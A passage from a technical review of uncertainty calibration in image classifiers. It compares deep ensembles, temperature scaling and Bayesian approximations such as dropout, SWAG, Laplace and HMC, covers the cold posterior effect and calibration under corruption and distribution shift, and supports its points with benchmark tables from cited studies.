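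*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) uses this inequality to show that an ensemble of calibrated members can be underconfident. If the members are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy, and the ensemble's confidence can't be higher than that. So if averaging raises accuracy, the ensemble must be underconfident by at least the size of the gain. Comparing each class's average predicted probability with its frequency would miss this. If 10% of the images are cats and every member gives "cat" an average probability of 10%, so does the ensemble, even though its confidence in its chosen answers is too low.

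Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, measured the effect with ResNets trained on CIFAR-100:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, uncorrected | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Ensemble of these networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each temperature-scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
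| Ensemble averaged first, then temperature-scaled | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

Calibrating the members made the ensemble's calibration much worse. About 7.6 points of its 13.2% ECE follow directly from the accuracy gain, and disagreement between the members accounts for most of the rest. NLL was also higher than for the ensemble of uncorrected networks, so the deterioration is not specific to ECE. The uncorrected members were overconfident, and averaging their predictions partly offset this. Rahaman and Thiery argue that early studies mostly tested overconfident members, which created the impression that ensembling improves calibration by itself.

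Their remedy is to average first and then fit a single temperature to the result. The fitted temperatures were consistently below 1, which means the ensembles were underconfident. The order of the two steps also helps explain why calibrate-then-pool was among the worst methods on ECE in *JUCAL*, as mentioned earlier.

For a fair comparison, the single network also needs a fitted temperature. With both corrected, the ensemble has a slightly higher ECE than the single networks (3.4% against 2.1%) but a far lower NLL (0.770 against 1.07). The ensemble is more accurate and better at separating easy images from hard ones, but it is not better calibrated. Gillis and Trappenberg likewise warn that common tests on familiar images overstate what ensembles gain unless the tests control for calibration.

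### Ensembles combined with softened labels

Training methods that lower confidence can make this problem worse. Mixup and label smoothing teach each network to avoid extreme probabilities, and averaging then lowers the confidence again. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, tested ensembles of four Wide ResNets:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
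|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.7% | 0.8% | 82.7% | 2.1% |
| Mixup | 97.1% | 6.2% | 83.9% | 9.4% |
| CAMixup | 97.0% | 1.9% | 83.7% | 5.2% |
| AugMix | 97.4% | 0.6% | 84.2% | 5.1% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose mixup over standard training and raise the ensemble's ECE several times over. On artificially corrupted images, however, where the networks were overconfident, mixup lowered the ensemble's ECE. Wen and colleagues propose CAMixup, which blends only images from classes on which the network is overconfident. It reversed much of the increase in ECE, but these ensembles were still worse calibrated than those with standard training.

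Mixup's softened labels are one proposed cause of the worse calibration. The CIFAR-10 results support this, because AugMix distorts the images but leaves the labels intact, and it did not harm calibration there. On CIFAR-100, however, AugMix also raised the ECE, from 2.1% to 5.1%, so softened labels cannot be the whole explanation.

Adding networks to an ensemble can worsen its calibration. When Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with mixup on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the ECE rose from 7.3% for one network to 12.4% for four and 13.9% for fifteen, while the Brier score improved from 0.464 to 0.432. Fitting a temperature to the averaged predictions of the fifteen networks reduced the ECE to 3.2% and the Brier score to 0.406. A developer can therefore keep mixup's accuracy gain if they recalibrate after averaging.

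### Would one larger network do as well?

An ensemble of five networks has five times as many weights as one member, so comparing the two is a little unfair. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compares ensembles with larger single networks of about the same accuracy. It challenges the common belief that disagreement among members gives ensembles a special ability to recognise unfamiliar images.

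The belief rests on a real observation, since members do disagree more on images from a new source, as Abe and colleagues also found. But each member also becomes more uncertain individually on such images. Abe and colleagues therefore compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members had the same average uncertainty. Disagreement on the two groups then differed by a few percent at most, in ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Disagreement thus added almost no evidence that an image was unfamiliar beyond what the members' own uncertainty provided. Mucsányi and colleagues later found strong correlations between the two parts of the entropy formula, which fits this result.

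A second experiment compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider ResNet. Both had Brier scores of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with gains correlated at 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. The gains of two ensembles with equal performance would be about as correlated. If averaging gave ensembles a distinct kind of information, the ensemble should have improved on different images than the wider network did.

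Gillis and Trappenberg, writing in 2026, still call ensembles the de facto gold standard because they beat approximate Bayesian methods in several benchmarks. They cite Fort and colleagues' explanation that networks trained from different starting points reach distinct solutions separated by regions of high loss, while many Bayesian approximations explore only the area around one solution. This is a good reason to prefer an ensemble to those approximations, but it does not address Abe and colleagues' comparison of ensembles with larger networks.

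The practical arguments for ensembles are stronger. Averaging the members' predictions guarantees an NLL and Brier score no worse than the members' average, but enlarging a network offers no such guarantee. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, extra depth and width raised ECE. Abe and colleagues accept that ensembling reliably improves a network and that training one large network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward. They see the choice between the two as a matter of budget.

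Their result also leaves the ensemble one use, which is to show whether networks trained on the same data could reach opposite confident answers. In the retinal example, a larger network might output 50% in both cases, which is enough to warn the doctor but would not show this. The information matters to a developer deciding whether to collect more training images. Abe and colleagues urge caution even here, because disagreement so closely follows the members' own uncertainty.

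### Members that share pretrained features

Most of the networks in that dispute started training from random weights. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network that has already learned general image features from a huge dataset, and adapt it to their own classes. If all members of an ensemble start from the same pretrained weights, they largely skip the first step of the recipe, which is to give each member different random starting weights.

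The extreme case is an ensemble whose members share a frozen pretrained network and each train only their own final layer, a linear classifier. With a penalty on large weights, the training loss of such a classifier has a single minimum, so every random start leads to the same solution if training runs long enough, and the members make the same predictions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues noted that randomly resampling the data is useful for models of this type, although it harmed their deep networks. Resampling would still not change the frozen features. If the network gives a rare lesion and healthy tissue the same features, no final layer can tell them apart, and all the members may be confidently wrong.

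Ensemble members that adapt the whole network have more room to differ, but Gillis and Trappenberg cite 2025 work by Kirsch in which implicit weight sharing in large models made an ensemble of nominally independent members behave like a much smaller one. When this happens, low disagreement reflects the members' common origin and is poor evidence that their answer is right.

Using different foundation models removes the common starting point, but the members may still make the same mistakes. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) tested six architectures on brain tumour scans. Any two gave the same answer on 95% to 98% of the images. All six were wrong on 52 of about 1,600 test images, and their simple average made about 73 errors. No ensemble with fitted weights was significantly more accurate than the best single model. Since the architectures differed, shared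 features are not the only possible cause. The models also learned from the same scans, and some images may be ambiguous or mislabelled. The simple average still had the best calibration of all the methods, with an ECE of 1.9%.

*When Foundation Models Disagree* (2026) found almost the reverse in scans of whole tissue slides. Combining features from five foundation models gave better accuracy than the best single model, but did not consistently improve calibration or the ranking of errors. Both patterns could arise because averaging lowers confidence. If the members are overconfident and accuracy stays the same, lower confidence matches accuracy more closely. If accuracy rises as confidence falls, the ensemble can become underconfident. The paper's own method of combining features did improve calibration, cutting ECE by 63% compared with the plain ensemble when it used three models on one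 dataset. The models therefore held useful information about uncertainty that simple combination did not use.

### Cheaper substitutes

Most lightweight ensembles save storage by sharing weights among their members, which can also remove the disagreement that makes an ensemble useful. In BatchEnsemble, for example, all members use one weight matrix per layer, and each member has only two short lists of numbers that rescale the layer's inputs and outputs (*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, 2026). For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a member adds 2,000 weights instead of a million.

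*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) examined four BatchEnsemble members in a small network for handwritten digits. They almost never disagreed, even on unfamiliar images, and their weights were nearly identical, while the members of a deep ensemble differed clearly in both respects. The network is tiny, but the result agrees with the paper's other tests, in which BatchEnsemble's epistemic uncertainty was close to zero. BatchEnsemble still performs respectably on ordinary images. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, it reached 96.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ECE of 1.8%, compared with 96.7% and 0.8% for the deep ensemble.

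Packed Ensembles instead divide one network into separate small ones. This keeps the members independent but leaves each with less capacity as their number grows. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) compared Packed Ensembles on CIFAR-100 with a method that lets members share some filters. Packed Ensembles did slightly better with two members, the methods performed equally with four, and sharing did better with more. The same paper proposed the sharing method, but the trade-off between independence and capacity applies to any network of fixed size.

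For pretrained models, *Classifier Ensemble for Efficient Uncertainty Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) trains several light classifiers on one shared network, which needs only a single pass through the expensive part. All the classifiers then depend on the same features. Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, let the members differ throughout the network. They factor each pretrained weight matrix as

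$$W = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

where $U$ and $V$ contain directions in the network's features and $\Sigma$ contains the strength of each direction. All members keep the same $U$ and $V$, but each trains its own $\Sigma$, starting from random changes of about 1%. By their formula, four members of a typical vision transformer add about 0.5% to the number of weights, plus a small final classifier for each member.

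Turkoglu and colleagues report that this method performs about as well as an ensemble of separately adapted models and is better calibrated than a single model. They tested it on images of flowers, textures and pets, and on CIFAR-100. The method saves storage, but each member still has to process every image with its own weights. It can only strengthen or weaken directions from pretraining, so it cannot add a feature the original model never learned. Turkoglu and colleagues also show that members come to weight these directions differently during training, but different weights can still produce the same predictions. A developer can check whether the predictions differ by counting how often two members choose different classes on validation images.

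## How reliable are Bayesian approximations?

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of a few networks trained from different random starts. Bayesian methods aim to average over every setting of the weights, counting each in proportion to its probability given the training data. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a deep network, so practical methods use approximations that take less computation. On ordinary test images, some of these make a single network's confidence more reliable with little extra computation. They have rarely beaten a deep ensemble, though, and a more faithful approximation can be worse calibrated.

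### The posterior and the average over it

Write $w$ for all the weights of a network and $\mathcal{D}$ for its training data. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each setting of the weights after seeing the data, called the posterior:

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(\mathcal{D} \mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'}$$

The prior, $p(w)$, is the probability of the weights before any data, usually a bell curve around zero for each weight. The likelihood, $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$, is the product of the probabilities that a network with weights $w$ gives to the true training labels. With a bell-curve prior, ordinary training with weight decay searches for the single most probable set of weights given the data.

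A Bayesian prediction for a new image $x$ averages over all settings:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\,dw \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s)$$

If only two weight settings were possible, with posterior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and they gave "cat" probabilities of 90% and 20%, the prediction would be 62% cat. A real network often has millions of weights, each adding a dimension to the integrals, and its posterior has many separate peaks. Neither integral has a closed-form solution, and a grid with ten values per weight would have $10^{1000}$ points for just 1,000 weights. The sum on the right avoids the grid, but it needs samples $w_s$ from the posterior, which are also hard to get.

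*JUCAL* points out that the exact average would be calibrated in a Bayesian sense if the prior were the true one, but developers do not know the true prior.

### What the cheap methods sample

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step. Developers normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs each image through the network many times with different units missing, and averages the results. Training takes no more computation than usual, but each prediction needs many passes. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) used 50 per image on CIFAR-10. The method assumes that networks with missing units vary about as much as networks drawn from the posterior. But the developer picks the dropout rate, and at a fixed rate the patterns of missing units are just as random after a million training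 images as after a thousand.

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, adjusted to match it as closely as possible. The usual choice, called mean-field, is an independent bell curve for each weight, from which the method samples. Gillis and Trappenberg note that this doubles the number of parameters, because each weight needs a mean and a width. In Seligmann and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, training took about five times as long as for one network, which is as long as a five-member ensemble would have taken.

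The independence assumption fails when weights compensate for each other. Suppose two features always appear together in the training images. The data then constrain the sum of their weights, but not how it is divided between them. If each weight has a posterior variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.9, the sum has a variance of only 0.2. The closest independent bell curves have a variance of 0.19 each, so their sum has a variance of 0.38. The approximation is therefore too uncertain about familiar images, which contain both features. It is far too certain about an image with only one of them, giving a variance of 0.19 when the correct value is 1. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) analyses the excess uncertainty on familiar inputs when the true posterior is also bell-shaped.

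The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network. It measures how sharply the loss curves around the final weights and fits a bell curve there, wide in directions where the loss is flat and narrow where it is steep. In Seligmann and colleagues' tests, training took the same time as for one network. The method's main weakness is that it assumes the curvature at the final weights describes the region around them. On satellite photographs taken in years absent from the training data, the Laplace version classified 37% of images correctly, compared with 52% for the ordinary network. Seligmann and colleagues attribute this to the approximation itself, since drawing more samples helped little.

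SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) saves copies of the weights at intervals late in training and fits a Gaussian to them, including their main correlations. Seligmann and colleagues usually saved 30 copies, and training took 1 to 1.5 times as long as training a single network. SWAG estimates the shape of the posterior from how the weights move during training. But how far they move also depends on the learning rate, which is unrelated to how much uncertainty remains given the data.

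Last-layer methods apply one of these ideas to the final layer and keep a single value for every other weight. Developers mostly use the Laplace approximation in this form. Variational inference also trains faster this way, though on three image datasets it still took 1.6 to 3.7 times as long as training one network. Last-layer methods rely on the earlier layers having extracted the right features, a weakness they share with ensembles whose members use the same frozen network.

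Single-pass distance-based methods lower confidence when an image's internal features lie far from those of the training images, without estimating a posterior over the network's weights. SNGP, for instance, replaces the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. This can help detect unfamiliar images, but it does not guarantee calibration on familiar ones. In Seligmann and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, SNGP was underconfident by 7.6 points.

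### A check against a far more expensive method

A Bayesian approximation can predict well without being close to the true posterior. To measure closeness, *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov et al., 2021) computed a reference with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC treats the posterior as a landscape, simulates a particle sliding across it, and records its position after each long slide. If HMC runs long enough, the recorded positions are samples from the true posterior.

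Izmailov and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) for a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, using 512 specialised chips. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and every step used the whole training set. They ran three separate chains, discarded the first 50 samples from each, and kept 720 in total. This took more than 60 million passes through the data, about 200,000 times the 300 epochs Seligmann and colleagues used to train an ordinary network of this type.

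Izmailov and colleagues then compared HMC with methods that need less computation. They measured how often each method and HMC predicted the same top class, and the total variation between their predicted probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. For example, the total variation between 90% cat, 10% dog and 80% cat, 20% dog is 0.10.

| Method | Accuracy | Same top class as HMC | Total variation from HMC |
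|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Best cheap sampling method | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| One HMC chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |

The ensemble came closer to the posterior than variational inference did, although its inventors did not design it as a Bayesian method. It had 50 members, ten times the recommended number, so the result overstates how close ordinary ensembles come to the posterior.

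The reference has errors too. About 91% of the predicted probabilities passed a standard test of whether the chains agreed, but some individual weights clearly failed it. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) re-examined the samples and found that the accuracy of the three chains differed by up to 8% on some kinds of corrupted images. The chains had apparently sampled different parts of the posterior.

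Seligmann and colleagues used the same HMC samples to test more methods. Dropout (0.132) and SWAG (0.130) were closer to HMC than their deep ensemble was (0.144), and an ensemble of SWAG networks was the closest of these (0.107). But the SWAG ensemble had the worst calibration in the CIFAR-10 comparison, with an ECE of 9.9%, all of it from underconfidence. The HMC average was also underconfident, by 6.8 points, so a method that closely matches HMC will reproduce that error.

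### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had already cast doubt on the posterior as a target. They sampled from a sharpened version of it,

$$p_T(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto \bigl(p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\,p(w)\bigr)^{1/T}$$

where $T = 1$ is the true posterior and a posterior with $T$ below 1 is called cold. This temperature acts on the probabilities of whole networks before averaging, whereas temperature scaling acts on the logits of a finished model. In the example with two settings, $T = 0.1$ turns the posterior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.98 and 0.02. Roughly speaking, the data count ten times.

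For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, averaging at $T = 1$ gave worse predictions than a single network trained in the ordinary way. Temperatures below 0.1 improved accuracy, NLL, the Brier score and ECE. Wenzel and colleagues also found that many earlier Bayesian papers had quietly used sharpened posteriors, two of them by accident. They questioned the value of approximating the true posterior more accurately if it predicts badly.

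One explanation is data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) shows that the usual implementation softens the likelihood by spreading the weight of one observation over all the altered copies of an image. Each copy then counts too little, and a cold posterior makes up for this. The best evidence is that the effect disappeared when Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation. But augmentation may not be the only cause. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024) cites an experiment by Nabarro and colleagues in which the effect persisted under a more principled form of augmentation.

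Aitchison offers another explanation, based on label curation. Benchmark builders often keep only images on which several people agree. If $H$ people independently chose "cat", the label provides as much evidence as $H$ observations, and a model that counts it once will be underconfident. This is a sensible reason to sharpen the likelihood, but Izmailov and colleagues saw no cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, although the labels are just as clean with or without it. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) likewise reports that curation accounts for only part of the effect.

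Other researchers blame the prior. Marek and colleagues describe experiments by Noci and colleagues in which the effect grew as the training set shrank. A poor prior would produce this pattern, because the prior has more influence when there is less data. But Izmailov and colleagues found that performance hardly depended on the width of the prior. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) may explain why nobody has settled on one cause, because it reproduced the effect with curation alone, data augmentation alone and the prior alone.

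Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, proved that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the cold posterior effect only if the posterior underfits, meaning it fits the training data too loosely. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate underfitting with a simple calculation. If a model with 100 classes began with all possible class probabilities equally plausible, one label would raise its expected probability for the true class to only 2/101, or about 2%. Counting the label 100 times would raise it to 101/200, or about 50%. Real priors over weights are not uniform over class probabilities, but Marek and colleagues observed similar underconfidence in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. At $T = 1$, its confidence on training images stayed low however wide they made the prior, while a cold posterior could raise it to 99%.

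The effect is therefore weak evidence against Bayesian averaging in general. Zhang showed that a sharpened posterior is also the exact posterior for a different prior and likelihood, and Marek and colleagues nearly matched the sharpened posterior's performance at $T = 1$ by using a prior that favours confident predictions. Approximation error can also justify sharpening. In the example of the two compensating weights, $T = 0.53$ would reduce the mean-field variance on familiar images from 0.38 to the correct 0.2. In practice, however, the Bayesian approach loses much of its appeal if a developer has to choose $T$ by its results on validation images, because this tunes confidence on held-out data, much as temperature scaling does with far less work.

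### Comparisons with ensembles and with temperature scaling

Seligmann and colleagues trained the same ResNet-20 with each method and tested it on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Main direction of error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 92.5% | 4.5% | Overconfident | 0.296 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 92.4% | 4.0% | Overconfident | 0.282 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 89.8% | 4.6% | Overconfident | 0.387 |
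| SWAG | 92.1% | 4.2% | Underconfident | 0.250 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.7% | 0.8% | Underconfident | 0.216 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4% | 1.0% | Little either way | 0.174 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 94.1% | 3.1% | Underconfident | 0.186 |
| Ensemble of SWAG networks | 94.0% | 9.9% | Underconfident | 0.258 |

In this table, dropout matched the ensemble's calibration with only one training run, though the ensemble was more accurate and had a clearly better NLL. Variational inference took about five times as much training as one network and worsened both accuracy and NLL. Combining an ensemble with dropout or SWAG worsened calibration, because averaging lowered confidence that was already low enough.

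HMC scored 90.3% on the same images with an NLL of 0.320, but this result can't be ranked against the others because Izmailov and colleagues used only 40,960 of the 50,000 training images and no augmentation. Under those conditions, an ordinary network reached 83.4%, and HMC had better accuracy and NLL than the ensemble of 50 networks.

The methods that take little compute ranked differently on another dataset, so a method's calibration on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to other images. Seligmann and colleagues adapted a pretrained ResNet-50 to recognise 182 animal species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. On validation images from the same source as the training set, the ordinary network had an ECE of 10.4%. Dropout lowered this to 10.0%, SWAG to 8.7%, last-layer variational inference to 7.5%, and last-layer Laplace, which had hardly helped on CIFAR-10, to 2.8%. Laplace may have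 done better here partly because it used a more detailed description of the curvature. Most of the ensembles can't be compared on these images because their scores nearly duplicate those from a different, shifted test set, probably by mistake.

The CIFAR-10 comparison has no temperature-scaled network, which is a serious gap. Dropout lowered ECE by 3.7 points, but fitting a single temperature has often lowered it as much on other networks, so the gain is poor evidence that averaging over weights did more than a simple correction could. A fair test would fit a temperature to every method in the table and then compare NLL. When Rahaman and Thiery did this for ensembles, the ensembles kept a large advantage over single networks.

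*VOLTA* compares its own classifier with temperature scaling, dropout, SWAG and seven other methods. It reports an ECE of 1.0% on CIFAR-10 for its classifier and 4.4% to 10.2% for the others. These baselines look suspiciously weak, because temperature scaling leaves most networks with an ECE of 1% to 3% on images like their training data, but here it did no better than 4.4%. *VOLTA*'s classifier also uses temperature scaling, so its low ECE isn't evidence against simple recalibration.

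Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, trained networks to separate real events in the sky, such as exploding stars, from artefacts in telescope images. They compared dropout and deep ensembles with a hybrid of their own, and call its calibration "competitive" with that of ensembles that need much more computation. The labelled test set has 4,820 detections, but these come from only 306 objects. Repeated pictures of one object are likely to share the same errors, so small differences in calibration would be weak evidence that one method is better than another.

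### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be told apart?

The entropy formula that splits an ensemble's uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts also works on samples from a posterior. Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC samples can disagree strongly, with some giving the true label of a test image a probability near 1 and others giving it a probability near 0. This disagreement does not establish that the two parts of the formula measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

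Benchmark results on separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty are not encouraging. In the ImageNet comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues, the two estimates were highly correlated for all twelve methods. *VOLTA* cites a 2022 comparison by Valdenegro-Toro and Mori, in which deep ensembles separated the two better than Monte Carlo dropout and two other sampling methods. These results are compatible, since the best method in a comparison can still separate them poorly.

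Research on cold posteriors points to a deeper problem with how classifiers model label noise. In regression, where a model predicts a number, developers can set the expected noise in the data directly. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the standard classification likelihood has no such setting, so developers use the same model for clean and noisy labels. The researchers consider CIFAR's training labels almost noise-free, yet a standard Bayesian network trained on them with augmentation estimates substantial aleatoric uncertainty. Cooling the posterior lowers this estimate even though the data stay the same.

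Cooling also changes the epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two possible networks have posterior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and one is certain an image shows a cat while the other is certain it shows a dog. The epistemic uncertainty is then 0.97 bits. At $T = 0.1$ it drops to 0.12 bits, as if the developer had collected more data. The dropout rate similarly affects Monte Carlo dropout, since it controls how much the sampled networks differ.

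*JUCAL* corrects the aleatoric and epistemic parts with two separately fitted scaling factors, so one part can rise while the other falls. This is more flexible than a single temperature, but with one label per validation image, a developer can test only the combined probability. Testing the aleatoric part requires several human judgments of the same image, like those that Peterson and colleagues collected. To test the epistemic part, a developer can retrain with more data and check whether epistemic uncertainty falls on the images where it was high.

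## Does confidence stay reliable when the images change?

Most of the results so far come from test images that share a source with the training images. In use, lenses get dirty, hospitals buy new scanners, and people submit pictures of things the network has no class for. Confidence usually falls less than accuracy on such images, so the network becomes overconfident, and a temperature fitted on familiar images does little to correct this. Deep ensembles and pretrained networks stay better calibrated, but good calibration on familiar images doesn't guarantee good calibration on new ones.

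### Corruptions, natural shifts and unknown classes

Researchers create corrupted images by using a program to add effects such as blur, noise or fog to ordinary test photographs. The original labels still apply, and the researchers control the amount of damage. Natural shifts, such as a new scanner, hospital or region, keep the same set of possible labels, but several things change together, often including how common each class is. When images show a class the model never learned, such as the meerkat shown to the ape-and-bear classifier, every answer is wrong, so ECE equals the average confidence. Testers instead check whether confidence is lower on these images than on familiar ones.

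When the labels still apply, the effect on calibration depends on how far confidence falls compared with accuracy. If the gap is average confidence minus accuracy, then

$$\text{gap after} = \text{gap before} + (\text{fall in accuracy} - \text{fall in confidence})$$

Suppose a network's average confidence on clear photographs is 90% and it classifies 90% of them correctly. In fog, its accuracy falls to 60% but its average confidence falls only to 80%, so it is overconfident by 20 percentage points and its ECE is at least 0.20.

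Temperature scaling brings the gap before the shift close to zero. But fitting the temperature on clear photographs gives no information about the terms in brackets, which depend on how the network's logits respond to fog.

### Why confidence can be high far from the training data

Many image networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of such a network approaches 100% as its input moves far enough away in almost any direction. The proof has four steps:

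1. As long as the same units stay positive and the same ones stay at zero, the network only multiplies and adds. Each logit is then a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.
2. There are finitely many patterns of positive and zero units. They divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many convex regions, which means that a straight line can never leave a region and come back to it.
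3. Multiplying all the pixel values of an image $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$ moves the input along a straight line. After some point, the line stays in one region for good.
4. In that region the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, with fixed weights $v_k$ and a fixed constant $a_k$. Unless two classes tie exactly, one of them has the largest $v_k \cdot x$, and its lead over the others grows without limit.

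For example, suppose there are two classes and the lead is $0.5\alpha - 2$. Confidence is 95% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.97% at $\alpha = 20$. A temperature of 2 halves the lead, which lowers these figures to 82% and 98%. Confidence still reaches 99.99% at $\alpha = 40$, so a fixed temperature can only delay the rise.

Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near particular training examples, assigns almost equal probability to every class when an input is far from all those examples.

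The ReLU theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have an upper limit, so Hein and colleagues also ran experiments. They scaled up images of random noise until a network trained on CIFAR-10 reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1. After they clipped the pixel values to the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these images.

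Real images that belonged to none of the network's ten classes had a milder effect. The network's average confidence was 95% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 76% on CIFAR-100. Spreading probability evenly across the ten classes would give a confidence of 10%.

Hein and colleagues also trained a network to spread its probability evenly across classes on noise, including noise they had altered to produce high confidence. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not drop. Its average confidence fell to 26% on house numbers but stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100. Training on noise therefore helped with pictures quite unlike the training set, but not with similar photographs of other objects.

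### The 2019 benchmark

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared the main methods of the time on shifted data. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then applied 16 types of corruption at five strengths to the test images. They fitted temperatures on clean validation images only. Their ensembles had ten members, and for dropout they averaged 128 passes with random units switched off.

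The table gives the median over the corrupted test sets and the upper quartile, the value that the worst quarter of them exceeded:

| Method | ImageNet ECE, median | ImageNet ECE, upper quartile | ImageNet Brier score, median | CIFAR-10 ECE, median | CIFAR-10 ECE, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
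| Dropout in the last layer only | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.723 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
| Dropout | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.754 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Ensemble | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.667 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling was better than no correction, and on CIFAR-10 it cut the median ECE by more than half. But it failed on severely damaged images. In a quarter of the CIFAR-10 settings, its ECE was above 0.18, although the same temperature worked well on clean images. The ensemble's lead was largest in these settings.

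Dropout had the second-lowest median ECE on ImageNet, but its Brier score was worse than the single network's at the median and both quartiles. Its confidence was closer to its accuracy, but its probabilities were less useful overall, which comparing ECE alone would not reveal.

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues checked whether ensembles did well only because they contain more weights. They doubled the number of filters in the single CIFAR-10 network, and it was no more accurate or better calibrated under medium and strong corruption. This evidence is useful, but the comparison was unequal because doubling the filters roughly quadruples the weights, whereas an ensemble of ten has ten times as many. Most of the ensemble's benefit came from the first five members. Abe and colleagues later found that one wider network could match an ensemble of four on a mild shift.

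The ranking of methods on an easy dataset did not carry over to a harder one. Variational inference was the best method on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, but Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on ImageNet.

Photographs of house numbers served as unknown classes for the CIFAR-10 networks. Temperature scaling spread the probability most widely over the ten classes, ensembles also spread it widely, and the last-layer methods did worse than the ordinary network. However, a temperature above 1 lowers confidence on every image, so a wide spread on house numbers does not show that temperature scaling separates them from familiar photographs.

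### Newer networks under corruption

Minderer and colleagues compared several types of network, whereas the 2019 benchmark had compared methods applied to one type. They found that the type of network affects calibration under shift too. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, both error and ECE generally rose with the strength of the corruption, but ECE rose more slowly for Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer than for the other families, with or without temperature scaling. They concluded that for some recent families the loss of accuracy was probably a bigger practical problem than miscalibration.

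Larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean images, but under strong corruption the larger models in most families were better calibrated, especially after temperature scaling. A developer who picked a small model for its lower ECE on clean images could therefore end up with a higher ECE in use.

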